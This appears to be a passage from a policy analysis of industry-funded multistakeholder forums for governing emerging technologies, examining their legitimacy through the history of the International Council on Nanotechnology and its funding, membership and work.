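# Industry-funded multistakeholder forums for governing new technologies, and their legitimacy

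## What these forums are and how their legitimacy is judged

An industry-funded forum is a standing body that coordinates research or writes guidance for a field, with firms in that field paying most of its costs. Such forums tend to appear when a technology is new, its risks are uncertain and few laws address it. Companies meet there with academics, officials and civil-society groups. Civil-society groups are non-profit organisations that speak for a public cause or constituency, such as environmental, consumer or rights groups; universities and trade associations are counted separately. Nanotechnology had such a forum in the 2000s. Artificial intelligence now has several, including the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum, which focuses on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Funding from the firms with the most at stake raises questions about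 whether a forum can be independent, whether outsiders should accept its guidance, and how the money affects civil-society groups' willingness to take part.

The usual argument for a forum is speed. Legal scholars call the gap between a technology and the law meant to govern it the "pacing problem". Gary Marchant writes in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that AI develops far faster than any traditional regulatory system can follow, and that many of its risks fall outside every existing agency's jurisdiction. International agreement on nanotechnology has also been slow. The risks of engineered nanomaterials reached the international agenda in 2003. Twelve years later, Malsch, Subramanian and colleagues (2015) reported in *Empowering citizens in international governance of nanotechnologies* that insiders expected final agreement on common norms to take another five to ten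 years, while products containing the materials kept entering the market.

The gap is filled mostly by soft law, meaning codes, guidelines and standards that set expectations but that government does not directly enforce. In a Carnegie Council interview (2021), Marchant included in this category a company's own rules, a profession's code of conduct and partnership programmes with non-governmental organisations. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites one survey of more than 600 AI soft-law programmes and a dataset of more than 1,400 AI standards. Hard law also relies on soft law. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Union's AI Act uses technical standards and codes of practice to turn its broad requirements into concrete obligations, and it gives industry a substantial part in shaping both. Voluntary guidance can therefore come closer to having the force of law than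 its writers' mandate would suggest.

Participants join these forums for different reasons. Firms get common terms, a share in writing the expectations they will later face, and perhaps a delay in regulation. Officials and academics get closer to data that technology companies generate and control, and critics get access to the companies. *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025), a study of two Partnership on AI projects on which Leibowicz had worked, notes that many of the Partnership's civil-society partners actively seek collaboration with industry to advance their own work and strengthen its technical side.

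The daily work of a forum is fairly mundane. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube launched one such forum, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), in 2017. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists 120 short pieces from its academic research arm, working groups of 178 people from 40 countries, guidebooks for members, and 14 activations of a procedure by which companies share information during an attack. Seven companies joined that year, including the AI developer Anthropic. Other bodies go further. *Input and Output Legitimacy of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives* (Mena and Palazzo, 2012) ranks them on four levels: those that only let members learn from one another, those that write standards of behaviour, those that audit compliance, and those that issue labels and certificates to members who comply.

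### Who pays, who sits, who decides, who checks

"Multistakeholder" means that participants come from several sectors, usually business, government, academia and civil society. The term does not specify who makes decisions, which causes much confusion about these bodies.

Member companies fund GIFCT. The founders have done so from the beginning and other members since 2021, according to GIFCT (2022). Its advisory committee includes six national governments, the European Union, a United Nations counter-terrorism body and a majority from civil society, and its chair must come from outside government. However, an Operating Board makes the decisions. It consists of Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, plus up to two other companies that the members elect each year. The board also periodically reviews and updates the advisory committee's composition, according to GIFCT's *Governance* page, so the companies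 help choose who advises them.

*A Human Rights Assessment of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism* (2021), by the consultancy BSR, found that non-companies take an active part in the forum's work but "decision-making power rests solely with companies". The report was unflattering even though the forum had paid for it. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* page records that the consultancy kept editorial control. BSR advised the forum to consider a multistakeholder decision model two years later, but in 2026 companies still hold every seat on the board.

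Forums can separate funding from voting power. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which sets quality criteria for carbon credits, states on its *Our funders* page that its rules give funders no power, rights or privileges in return for their money. Mena and Palazzo describe the Fair Labor Association, whose board has equal numbers of academics, companies and non-governmental organisations, and the Kimberley Process on conflict diamonds, where governments alone make the decisions, after consulting the other participants.

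Checking compliance is a separate job, which can be done by the firm itself, the forum, a paid commercial auditor, or an independent civil-society or government body. Mena and Palazzo expect compliance to be highest when an independent body does the checking and lowest when firms report on themselves. GIFCT used a partner to vet members against its criteria until 2025, when it brought the work in-house. Such checks are the main business of a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that writes and applies rules for its own members, sometimes under a government agency's supervision. Without a trusted outside verifier, the whole arrangement depends on reputation and contracts, so *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models while they are in use, rates pure industry self-regulation the weakest of its four scenarios. The study does not cover consortia that set up accredited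 laboratories or independent auditors, which could score better.

### Three kinds of legitimacy

A body is legitimate, roughly, when people have reason to accept its decisions even if they would have preferred others. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998) draws two grounds for this acceptance from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Decisions should originate in the authentic preferences of those they bind (input), and they should serve the common interest by dealing with problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot solve (output). For a forum, input legitimacy is the acceptance it earns by giving those affected a say in its decisions, and output legitimacy is the acceptance it earns by solving the problem.

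Evidence of input legitimacy would be that affected groups hold votes and have changed at least one decision. Evidence against it would be that these groups are absent, or can only give advice that the board may ignore. A long membership list proves little, because it can still underrepresent the people affected. Mena and Palazzo mention the EU Water Initiative, which tried to improve water supply in sub-Saharan Africa with plenty of European participants but too few African ones.

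The proposed criteria for output legitimacy are coverage (whether the rules bind most of the relevant firms), efficacy (whether they address the real hazard) and enforcement (whether somebody acts on breaches). A forum has less output legitimacy if big firms stay outside it or its standards require only the cheapest changes. The number of reports it publishes is almost no evidence either way.

Vivien Schmidt named the procedure between input and output "throughput" in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013). She judges it by the efficacy, accountability and transparency of the process and by its inclusiveness and openness to consultation. Throughput legitimacy is the acceptance a body earns because its procedure is open, fair and accountable. Published budgets, voting rules and conflicts of interest are evidence for it, but they are not sufficient, because accountability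 also requires a specific audience that can make decision-makers answer for their decisions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates accountability as strong when an independent audience gets information, can debate it and can pass judgement with consequences, strained when the information depends on self-reporting, and failing when any of those elements is missing.

A forum's legitimacy is not simply the sum of these grounds of acceptance. Scharpf saw that seeking consensus among people with conflicting interests, though excellent for input legitimacy, may prevent any effective solution. Kruuse, Tangbæk and colleagues, in *Navigating Input and Output Legitimacy in Multi-stakeholder Initiatives*, see a similar tension in private bodies that include many kinds of organisation. Schmidt argues that good results may make up for thin participation, and participation for mediocre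 results, but that good procedure makes up for neither, while biased or corrupt procedure discredits both. If she is right, publishing the minutes will not make a forum legitimate when affected groups have shunned it, and a funding scandal can discredit a forum whose technical work is sound.

Scharpf and Schmidt were writing about governments, which can compel obedience, so it is unclear how much of their framework should apply to a body that only gives advice. Mena and Palazzo exclude pure learning platforms from their tests, because only bodies that try to make rules take on a state-like function. That seems right, but a voluntary guideline needs a more legitimate origin once a statute or a regulator relies on it. Gombert and Ruehle, in *Beyond Black and White*, complain that studies of these bodies don't clearly separate descriptive legitimacy (whether people do accept a body) from normative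 legitimacy (whether they ought to). An environmental group's refusal to join is direct evidence only about descriptive legitimacy, because the group might be wrong to reject the body.

### How money acts without a bribe

Critics of industry funding usually fear either capture or co-optation. Capture happens when the interests a body exists to check gain control of its agenda or decisions. Co-optation happens when membership, money or access makes a critic less critical, so that the critic's name lends support to something they would otherwise oppose. Both can happen without bribery, and without anyone feeling that they have done wrong.

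*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial distraction", in which a company funds real and even important research that draws attention away from its own products. Coca-Cola paid for work on sedentary lifestyles and obesity, and technology companies have favoured studies of how users spread misinformation over studies of product design. The findings may all be true. A forum's agenda could be skewed in the same way if it studied what its funders already study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that company research on AI safety, measured by citations, is most dominant in model alignment and testing before release. A forum that kept to those topics could do excellent work for years without studying the harms that appear after release.

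A funder can also choose staff and contractors whose outlook suits it from a varied pool of honest researchers, without interfering in their work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection", and its effects grow as the chosen researchers publish more and rise to senior posts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites a finding that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some time worked for Big Tech or received its money. Such ties do not prove that a researcher is biased, but they are common enough to make an expert panel without them hard to assemble.

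Whoever designs the studies can also influence the findings by choosing the statistical standards. Meta's researchers accepted a lenient significance threshold (p below 0.1) when they looked for benefits to well-being. Collaborations on possible harm to the 2020 election corrected strictly for the number of outcomes tested. That correction raised the p-value for a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform from 0.015 to 0.076, so the result was no longer significant. Strict correction is good practice, but the problem is that possible harms were held to a stricter standard than possible benefits.

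The possibility that a funder will withdraw influences a forum even when nobody mentions it. If four firms pay equal shares, losing one costs the forum a quarter of its budget, compared with 2.5% if forty firms pay equally. The director of a forum with four such funders will therefore hesitate over a report that singles out one of them. Rules that deny funders any privileges, like the carbon-market council's, do not remove this influence, because a funder without a vote can still stop paying.

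Staff time may matter more. A large company can send a specialist to every drafting call, while a small charity may have one person for the whole subject. Malsch and colleagues found that talks on nanomaterial norms were broad between about 2003 and 2012, with trade unions and campaign groups taking part. Afterwards, participation narrowed mainly to experts and multinational companies, who typically met behind closed doors in standards bodies and expert committees. They do not attribute the change to staffing, though unequal staffing would produce the same pattern.

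Finally, a forum can draw legitimacy from the reputation of those who join. A company's own research looks less trustworthy than independent research, so supporting outside researchers makes the company look more legitimate, and having a respected group as a member can do the same for a forum. The Transnational Institute (2023), a campaigning research organisation, accuses GFANZ, a climate alliance of financial firms, of using participants in this way, saying that academics and non-governmental organisations appear as expert advisers while the finance corporations keep control.

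The routes by which these effects occur are well documented, but nobody has measured how large the effects are in forums of this type. Much of the evidence comes from tobacco, medicine and food, and it mostly concerns individual researchers. Even on conference sponsorship, *Corporate sponsorship of computer science conferences* (2026) describes the earlier studies as generally qualitative or confined to a few sponsors.

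### Whether a civil-society group joins

A group that receives an invitation faces a calculation, whether or not it writes one down. It joins if

(added chance of changing the outcome × value of the change) > staff cost + cost of lending its name.

A group that can already put pressure on companies through the courts or the newspapers should count only what membership adds, and subtract any freedom to criticise that it would lose by joining.

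These figures are illustrative and in arbitrary units. Suppose the change is worth 100 to the group and membership raises the chance of achieving it by 0.10, for an expected gain of 10. If the group loses 4 in staff time and 8 by lending its name, the total loss is 12, so it refuses to join. Now suppose the forum offers voting seats, which double the added chance to 0.20, and takes its money through an independent foundation, which halves the loss from lending the name to 4. The expected gain is now 20 and the loss is 8, so the group joins. Either reform would have been enough here, since voting seats alone give a gain of 20 against a loss of 12, and the foundation alone gives 10 against 8.

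The forum could pay the group for its time, which would remove the staff cost of 4. But a group paid by industry has more to explain to its supporters. If the loss from lending its name rises from 8 to 11 as a result, the group still refuses, because it would gain only 10.

Groups also respond to one another's decisions. When the most sceptical group stays out, a milder one that joins looks more like cover for the companies, so joining does more damage to its reputation. For example, suppose four groups decide in turn whether to join. Each has an expected gain of 14 and a staff cost of 4, so it joins only if the reputational damage is less than 10. Each earlier refusal adds 2 to that damage.

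| Group | Cost of lending its name, with no refusals | Earlier refusals | Cost when it decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 0 | 11 | Refuses |
| B | 9 | 1 | 11 | Refuses |
| C | 7 | 2 | 11 | Refuses |
| D | 5 | 3 | 11 | Refuses |

If A's cost had been 9, all four would have joined, because B, C and D's own objections were not strong enough to keep them out. Mena and Palazzo describe the reverse effect among companies, where a highly visible firm that signs up to a standard draws in its suppliers and competitors.

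One group's refusal to join a forum does not inevitably lead others to refuse. A forum that has lost its first three choices badly needs the fourth, so that group can ask for votes, a budget or a public right of dissent, any of which raises its chance of changing something. But it has to know that the others refused, and the companies have to be willing to agree to its terms. The order of refusals also affects how to interpret them. All three environmental groups that nanotechnology's leading forum invited in 2004 declined, but the count alone doesn't show whether each group judged the forum separately, or one did and the other two declined because they did not want to be seen joining alone.

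## The International Council on Nanotechnology

Nanomaterials are engineered at the scale of billionths of a metre. Particles that small have far more surface for their weight than larger grains of the same substance, so they tend to react more readily, and some conduct electricity or absorb light differently. Manufacturers were already putting them into sunscreens, coatings and composites in the early 2000s, before toxicologists knew whether a substance that is harmless in bulk stays harmless at that size. John Howard, head of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, told a conference in June 2004 that very little was known about the danger, although studies had found the tiniest particles more toxic than larger ones, weight for weight. *NanoGeoPolitics* (2005), by the Canadian campaign group ETC Group, quotes Howard and cites a British estimate from autumn 2004 that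 production might expose about 500 workers in the United Kingdom to nanoparticles, and handling another 10,000. American chemicals law required a safety review for new substances, but it was unclear whether a nanoscale version of an approved chemical counted as new.

Companies also feared that the public would turn against nanotechnology, as many people had turned against genetically modified crops. In 2002, ETC Group had called for a moratorium on releasing manufactured nanoparticles until laboratories had protective protocols and governments had suitable rules. A forum that took up safety early could address both the hazard and the threat to sales, so outsiders had difficulty telling which its sponsors cared about more.

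The Center for Biological and Environmental Nanotechnology opened at Rice University in Houston in 2001 as one of the first six nanotechnology research centres that the US National Science Foundation funded. In March 2004 its director, the chemist Vicki Colvin, told President Bush's science advisers that scientists had "no consensus" about the safety of engineered nanomaterials, as the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported in *President's S&T Council Briefed on Nanotechnology Issues* (2004). The centre's industrial sponsors were encouraging it to talk more widely with groups that nanotechnology might affect or that might campaign about it, and in October 2004 it set up the International Council on Nanotechnology for that purpose.

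Industry gave the new Council $500,000, according to the venture investor Pearl Chin. The founding sponsors were DuPont, Procter and Gamble, Intel, L'Oréal, Mitsubishi and Swiss Re. Their interests only partly overlapped, and one of them, Swiss Re, wanted stricter rules. As a reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers, it stood to pay if nanoparticles turned out to be as harmful as asbestos. In 2004 it had published an 80-page report that called for precautionary regulation.

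Rice's launch release named two university academics as the Council's key non-profit participants. The environmental groups that the Council had wanted were missing.

### Three invitations declined

The Council had invited representatives of three environmental groups, but none had agreed to join by its first meeting on 28 October 2004. The groups had declined "for now" because they doubted that the initiative would serve the public interest. Rick Weiss broke the story in the *Washington Post* that morning, and NanoBot's nanotechnology blog post *Nano-Economics in Lowell, Mass* (2004) reproduces the opening paragraphs of his article.

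In *Nanotech Environmental Activist Shenanigans*, Chin relays the reasons Weiss collected. Jennifer Sass of the Natural Resources Defense Council, a large American environmental group, thought the Council's "heart is in the right place" but feared that industry funding might heavily influence it. Scott Walsh of Environmental Defense, a group known for working with companies, had similar concerns. He attended the meeting to listen but did not become a member.

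Pat Mooney of ETC Group also complained that the Council called itself international because it included one Japanese and one French company, while it left out two-thirds of the globe and most of the world's poor. Mooney disliked the tone too, which seemed to be about how to "convince society we're nice guys".

One of the three, a campaigner, told Weiss that he had asked the Council to take his name off its membership list because it seemed more interested in calming the public than in dealing with the risks. The Council had evidently listed him before he had agreed to join or had any say in what it did.

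Nine months later, ETC Group, which had attended as an observer, published its own account of the day. The Rice centre had posted research proposals for the meeting that looked to ETC Group more like market studies with focus groups than scientific projects. By midday they had disappeared from the Council's website, though ETC Group does not say who had them removed. By its account, the companies arrived eager to discuss regulation, while the civil-society observers insisted on discussing wider social questions and countries outside the rich world. By evening the companies had reluctantly agreed to talk about social issues, but the groups doubted their commitment and "stayed clear". This is one side's version, and ETC Group distrusted the whole venture, but it is specific enough to take seriously. It suggests that the observers may have won some concessions in a single day without joining.

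In principle, the objection to the money is separate from the others. If a charitable foundation had paid the whole $500,000, Sass's stated worry would not have applied. Mooney's complaint about absent countries would have remained, as would the complaint about purpose if the opening projects had been the same. In practice, the objections to money and purpose reinforce each other, because anyone who suspects that companies are paying for public acceptance will take the list of sponsors as evidence of the forum's purpose.

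Sass's and Walsh's organisations were willing to appear beside chemical companies elsewhere. This helps to show how much the money mattered in their decision to stay out, since the companies' presence was not the reason. Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology prof boggles nano community* reproduces a list that names both organisations with DuPont, BASF and a nanotechnology trade association, apparently as joint supporters of more research into the risks. Environmental Defense later worked with DuPont to develop a framework for managing nanomaterial risks.

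The Natural Resources Defense Council also disliked voluntary arrangements that companies did not fund. When the US Environmental Protection Agency considered a voluntary scheme for nanomaterials in 2005, the group called it "inadequate and inappropriate" in comments filed with 17 other organisations, including ETC Group. They wanted the agency to treat every engineered nanomaterial as a new substance, and as hazardous until someone showed otherwise. The group could pursue these demands by lobbying the regulator and invoking the law, and would have gained little from a body that could only inform and advise. Different funding might have made Sass less suspicious of the Council, but it would not have made the Council more useful to her organisation.

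Mooney's reasons differed so much from Sass's and Walsh's that ETC Group probably decided independently. Sass and Walsh shared a reason, which they may have reached separately or by talking to each other. All three decided before the Council had done any work, so they could judge only its design and sponsors.

### The case for taking industry's money

Chin's article, which is openly hostile to the activists, gives the fullest defence of the Council. Chin argues that companies must pay for such a body because they cannot sell their products without showing that they are dealing with society's concerns. In Chin's view, the Council would hardly have turned down money from elsewhere, and the critics had not offered to raise any. The critics could also have helped to shape its membership and aims while it was forming, but they seemed to be waiting for an invitation. Chin adds that calming the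 public is compatible with reducing the risks, since the public would not stay calm if companies did nothing about them.

The last point is right, since a forum might serve its sponsors' reputations and still do good safety research. The market argument is weaker. Buyers stop buying a dangerous product when they know what is in it and the harm follows quickly, and neither condition held for unlabelled nanoparticles whose effects might take decades to appear. Carolyn Cairns of Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, drew the opposite lesson from the industrial past. Cairns (2008), *Comments of Carolyn Nunley Cairns MPH, to the National Research Council Committee*, gives the "disastrous decisions" to use lead and asbestos as the reason consumers expect government to fund a public strategy of safety research.

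Chin's complaint that nobody offered other money has some force, since a body needs income to operate, but it applies to the founders as much as to their critics. Money from outside industry existed for work on nanotechnology. ETC Group's report thanks a Canadian public agency, a Swedish programme and several foundations, including the Ford Foundation, and the Council itself later won public grants. Invited participants also do not usually pay for a meeting, especially when their main contribution is independence from the hosts.

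The most practical criticism came from the business side. In *Thanks, but No Thanks*, Harper, a nanotechnology consultant, contrasts the American quarrel with Europe, where Greenpeace, ETC Group, companies and academics regularly met on decent terms. Harper thought that the Council should have involved environmental groups from the beginning. Inviting them after asking for donations from "the industrial players who have the most to lose" would make them "rightly suspicious". If Harper has the sequence right, the sponsors were in place before the groups heard of the Council, so Chin is wrong to suggest that the groups could have shaped it. The mistake would have been easy to avoid, because the same companies could have given the same sum a few months later to a body whose purpose the groups had helped to write.

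### A database, a survey and a research agenda

The Council's first product came from the chemical industry. A team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had compiled a database of research on nanomaterial safety for an industry board, and the board gave it to the Council in the spring of 2005. The Council put it online that August, and later updated it weekly and presented it as a "virtual journal" of abstracts and links. The industry origin is less troubling than it sounds, because the database pointed to papers that scientists had published elsewhere, anyone could search it, and a missing study would have been fairly easy to notice. Kristen Kulinowski, a chemist at Rice who directed the Council, gives its size as 4,500 records in *Nanoinformatics Resources for Nano Environmental, Health and Safety*.

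In 2009 Kulinowski complained on the Council's blog that the field had gone from virtually no data in 2001 to arguably too much, yet every report still concluded that nobody knew enough to quantify the risks. The Council had once expected to assess the research itself and had written a few background papers. It now asked readers to rate studies from one to five stars, partly so that journalists and the public could tell good research from bad. Some academics predicted anonymous attacks. *Nanoinformatics*, a collection of the Council's blog posts, records that readers rated 33 of more than 3,800 papers in nearly nine months. With under 1% of papers rated, the system gave non-experts little help in deciding which studies to believe.

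For its first substantial study, the Council (ICON) paid a team at the University of California, Santa Barbara, $55,000 to find out how workplaces were handling nanomaterials. In October 2006 the team reviewed earlier attempts to collect good practice. According to *ICON Report Finds Nanotech Policies Lacking* (2006), a trade-press account, those attempts had not systematically documented what different kinds of workplace in different regions did, and some of the documents were not public. The team then questioned firms and laboratories, and in November it reported on 64 organisations in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia. Most handled nanomaterials by the methods they used for other chemicals and did little to address risks specific to the nanoscale. When asked, they generally recommended disposing of nanomaterials as hazardous waste, but they seldom passed that advice on to their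 customers.

The survey's findings were useful and mildly embarrassing to the industry, but they came only from organisations that chose to respond, describing their own conduct. Careless firms had good reason to ignore the survey, so actual practice was probably worse than it suggested.

The Council's most ambitious project was an international research agenda. David Berube, the Council's communications director, set out the plan in January 2007 in *NanoESH Research Needs Assessment Project*. Two workshops would build on the US government's list of research needs. The first would produce a matrix matching the properties of materials with their behaviour in living things. The second would use the matrix to assess the potential risk of whole classes of nanomaterial. This approach would have been valuable if it had worked, because new materials were appearing faster than anyone could test them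 one by one. A reliable link between, say, surface charge and cell damage would let a toxicologist predict a particle's hazard before anyone had tested it in animals.

More than 70 experts from 13 countries attended the two workshops in January and June 2007. The US National Institutes of Health hosted the first, near Washington, and Swiss Re the second, near Zurich. The National Science Foundation supported the project with a grant. The resulting report appeared in May 2008. According to Nanowerk's *International Council on Nanotechnology releases global research needs assessment* (2008), it listed 26 research needs for predicting how nanoparticles interact with living things and six more for managing risk, with goals for two, five and ten years. Participants asked for screening tools, studies of the dose people actually receive, shared reference materials and a common vocabulary. Colvin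 thought the central task, building computer models to predict these biological interactions, might take ten years.

Berube had promised that the second workshop would ultimately lead to a science-based assessment of risk by class, but the experts' report instead listed what they would need to know first. Lack of knowledge is a better explanation for this than reluctance among sponsors. Laboratories still disagreed about how to measure a particle, so a ranking of materials by danger would have had little evidence to support it.

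A third workshop, in March 2009, brought together 57 experts from the United States, Europe and Australia to discuss the design and disposal of nanomaterials. Its supporters included the National Science Foundation and a British government science network. Waste disposal was a fairly new topic, but on the rest the published summary repeated several of the earlier recommendations, and Kulinowski remarked in the International Council on Nanotechnology's *Advancing Eco-Responsible Nanotechnology* (2009) on "how little has changed". The Council could tell funders what research was needed but could not make them pay for it, and its own budget was far too small to fill the gap. The US government was due to spend more than $1 billion on nanotechnology in 2006, including about $80 million (8%) for "societal dimensions", which was more than a hundred times the Council's starting fund.

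### The GoodNanoGuide

The GoodNanoGuide, a website of practical advice on handling nanomaterials at work, was the closest the Council came to writing soft law. It began as a proposal for a "Good Practices Wiki" that, according to Technology Law Source, companies and other users could keep up to date. Kulinowski launched it in June 2009 before about 1,000 occupational-safety professionals in Toronto.

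Anyone could read the guide without registering. People who registered as "Community Members" could comment, and "Expert Providers" could write and edit the protocols. According to EPOnline's *Nanotechnology Council Launches Open-source Wiki* (2009), experts in nanotechnology, occupational safety and business had developed the project, and a committee from North America and Europe governed it. The guide had three levels of material, from an introduction for beginners to detailed protocols for particular tasks.

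These tiers were based on expertise, regardless of employer. A safety officer at a sponsoring company could presumably edit on the same terms as a government scientist, while a worker without credentials could only comment. This arrangement is sensible for writing instructions on ventilating a spray booth, since the company's officer may know most about it. It would be a poor way to decide how much exposure is acceptable, because the worker has a stake in that decision that expertise does not replace.

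In 2009 the *European Respiratory Journal* published a clinical study of seven women in China who had fallen ill after spraying a plastic-based paste in a closed room. Their extractor fan had broken five months before the symptoms began, and their only protection was cotton gauze masks, which they wore irregularly. Doctors found particles about 30 nanometres wide in their lungs, and two of the women died. Kulinowski called the evidence implicating nanoparticles "persuasive", but noted that nobody had established what the particles were made of, what dose the women had received, or whether other chemicals had contributed. The guide already recommended ventilation for this kind of spraying.

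The women fell ill well before the guide existed, so their case can't show whether it worked, but it is relevant to Mooney's complaint of 2004. Some of the people in most danger worked in places with no representative on the guide's governing committee, for employers who might never look at an American website. Kulinowski suggested that international trade agreements might help enforce protection for workers, an unusually political proposal for this Council.

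There is little evidence of the guide's effect. Kulinowski's slides report about 6,000 visits a month to the Council's main website and a mailing list of 1,100 people in 41 countries, and the blog reports a sharp rise in visits to the guide during its launch. These figures don't show how many workplaces changed their practices.

### Members, committees and the end

Rice's centre administered the Council throughout, so a university managed the work rather than the sponsors. Under the centre were a steering committee and an executive committee. The Council's blog names five people who served on one or the other in 2009: Colvin and Kulinowski from Rice, Barbara Karn of the Environmental Protection Agency, Mary Beth Miller of the nanotube maker Unidym, and Andrew Maynard of the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research programme in Washington. Only Miller worked for a company. However,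 the blog named these five because a law journal had listed them among the ten leading experts on nanomaterial safety, so they are not a random sample of the committees.

The voting rules are harder to establish. Surviving public accounts describe the Council as a network of scholars, industrialists, officials and public-interest advocates, but do not specify how many seats each sector had, whether sponsors had their own votes, or who could block a project. An environmental group deciding whether to join would have wanted to know these rules first. Because the Council depended on trust, leaving them obscure was a weakness in its throughput legitimacy.

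Some public-interest participation came later. *International Council on Nanotechnology*, an undated entry in a directory of US-European scientific cooperation, lists 13 American partners.

| Sector | Partners listed |
|---|---|
| Companies, a law firm and a trade association | Intel, Lockheed Martin, Unidym, Bracewell & Giuliani, NanoBusiness Alliance |
| Government bodies and laboratories | Environmental Protection Agency, National Nanotechnology Initiative, Sandia National Laboratories |
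| Universities | North Carolina State, Michigan, Rochester |
| Other non-profit organisations | Consumers Union, Foresight Institute |

Consumers Union is the only consumer or environmental campaign group on the list. The Foresight Institute is a think tank that grew out of enthusiasm for advanced nanotechnology, and it can hardly be considered a check on industry. The two American groups that declined in 2004 are not on the list.

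Consumers Union had its own magazine, product investigations and a public reputation that did not depend on the Council, so it could take part without giving up its other means of pressure. It does not seem to have softened. In October 2007, Cairns and Kulinowski sat on the same panel for the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Join "Consumers Talk Nano"*, an online public dialogue. Seven months later, Cairns told a federal review committee that government should fund the safety research. One example can't rule out co-optation, particularly as it is unclear when Consumers Union joined, but Cairns's statement is at least the opposite of what one would expect from a co-opted group.

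Environmental Defense, by then called the Environmental Defense Fund, also resumed contact. Its senior scientist Richard Denison spoke at the release of the research agenda in May 2008, according to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *International Council on Nanotechnology Launches Global Research Needs Assessment* (2008). Speaking at an event is a much smaller commitment than membership, because a group can praise or criticise one report and leave without being listed as a member.

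Much less is known about how the Council ended than about how it began. In 2010 Kulinowski's team won a federal grant to develop safety training for small firms that handled nanomaterials. The grant was the largest of 16 awarded from 168 applications, and the team's partners included a chemical workers' union centre. Caprio (2011), in *NanoBusiness Endorses Introduction to Safe Handling of Nanomaterials*, was still recommending her course and the GoodNanoGuide that March. There is no known later announcement that the Council had closed, or of a reason for closing. The National Science Foundation usually supported centres like Rice's for about ten years, so the Council's host would have been near the end of its grant in 2011. That may be why the Council faded, but this is a guess, and a withdrawal by sponsors would fit the same facts.

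### Whether the money shows in the work

There is little sign that the Council buried or softened bad news, as one would expect if its sponsors had controlled what it published. Its first commissioned report found the industry's documentation of safety practice inadequate and partly hidden, and the Council announced this in a press release. When the Chinese case appeared, the Council's director called the evidence persuasive within hours, although a cautious sponsor could have cited plenty of uncertainties as reasons to wait. The database made every published toxicity study easier to find, for campaigners as much as for companies.

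But this bad news was about the industry in general, or about a factory with no known link to a sponsor. A report that firms as a whole keep poor records does very little harm to DuPont or L'Oréal, but a study of one sponsor's product could harm that sponsor a great deal. None of the Council's main projects was such a study. If the six founders had paid equal shares of the $500,000, losing one would have cost the Council about $83,000, more than the entire Santa Barbara survey cost.

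The Council's choice of subjects adds to the suspicion of sponsor influence. It concentrated on laboratories and workplaces, though two of its founding sponsors, L'Oréal and Procter and Gamble, sold products that people put on their skin. There was at least one exception. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies describes a workshop, involving the Council and others, held after users of a product marketed as nanotechnology reported breathing problems. It was unclear whether the product contained any nanoparticles. Starting with the workplace is also reasonable, since workers are usually exposed to a new material first and in the largest amounts. The Council's focus is consistent with both sponsors' convenience and ordinary public-health priorities, so it is not enough to show which of them explains the choice.

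The Council almost completely dropped the wider social questions, although ETC Group reported that companies had agreed at the end of the first meeting to discuss them globally. By 2007 the Council described its mission as developing and communicating information about environmental and health risks, and its main projects kept to that. They did not address who would own the technology, how it would affect countries that export raw materials, or whether some uses should be refused. This is the strongest evidence that the groups had judged the Council correctly, but by staying out because they expected a narrow agenda, they also helped to make it narrow. They were the most likely to insist on those subjects, and the scientists, officials and companies who took part mostly wanted to talk about toxicology.

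A long research agenda can also help firms by delaying regulation. Arun Majumdar, one of the US government's nanotechnology advisers, summed up the official approach as "Do research before we do anything", while hundreds of products were already on sale. A ten-year programme to model how particles behave in the body suits anyone who wants regulation to wait for complete knowledge, even if every scientist on it is honest. This resembles the industrial distraction that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe. But the Council did not tell regulators to wait, and it advised protecting workers before the research was complete. When the hazard is unknown, Kulinowski wrote, "do everything you can to minimize exposure".

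Public funding makes the effect of private funding even harder to isolate. The National Science Foundation supported all three workshops directly or through the project's grant, a government institute hosted one of them, and the agenda started from a list that federal agencies had drawn up. Sally Tinkle of the National Institutes of Health said the result could inform the federal strategy. An entirely public body run by the same chemists might well have produced much the same list of 32 research needs. The chemists wanted predictive models for scientific reasons, and the government wanted a successful nanotechnology industry nearly as much as the companies did.

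## Two nanotechnology bodies paid for differently

Environmental Defense declined to join the industry-funded Council in October 2004. A year later it announced a partnership with DuPont, one of the Council's founding sponsors. Both arrangements concerned nanotechnology and involved DuPont, so their differences help show what Environmental Defense had objected to in the Council.

The group seems to have initiated the partnership. *Framing the DuPont/ED Nano Risk Framework* (Goode, 2007) reports that the group became interested in nanotechnology for its possible uses in energy and the environment, and learned of the safety concerns later. It then looked for a corporate partner, as it usually did, and DuPont was willing. In June 2005 DuPont's chief executive, Chad Holliday, and the group's president, Fred Krupp, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that a joint effort could set interim standards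 while governments were still writing regulations. They also wanted the US government to raise the share of its nanotechnology budget spent on social and environmental risks from 4% to about 10%.

The fullest account of the funding comes from a hostile source, SourceWatch, a wiki that tracks corporate public relations. Its entry *Environmental Defense Dances With DuPont On Nanotechnology* quotes Krupp as saying that the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies had supported "in part" the group's work to develop the partnership. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a charitable funder, and the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, ran that project together. SourceWatch mentions no payment from DuPont, though it would have had every reason to report one. But Krupp's statement does not explain who covered the rest of the group's costs, and the partners published neither their agreement nor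 a summary of it when they announced the arrangement. Environmental Defense probably took no company money for this work, but the public record does not confirm this.

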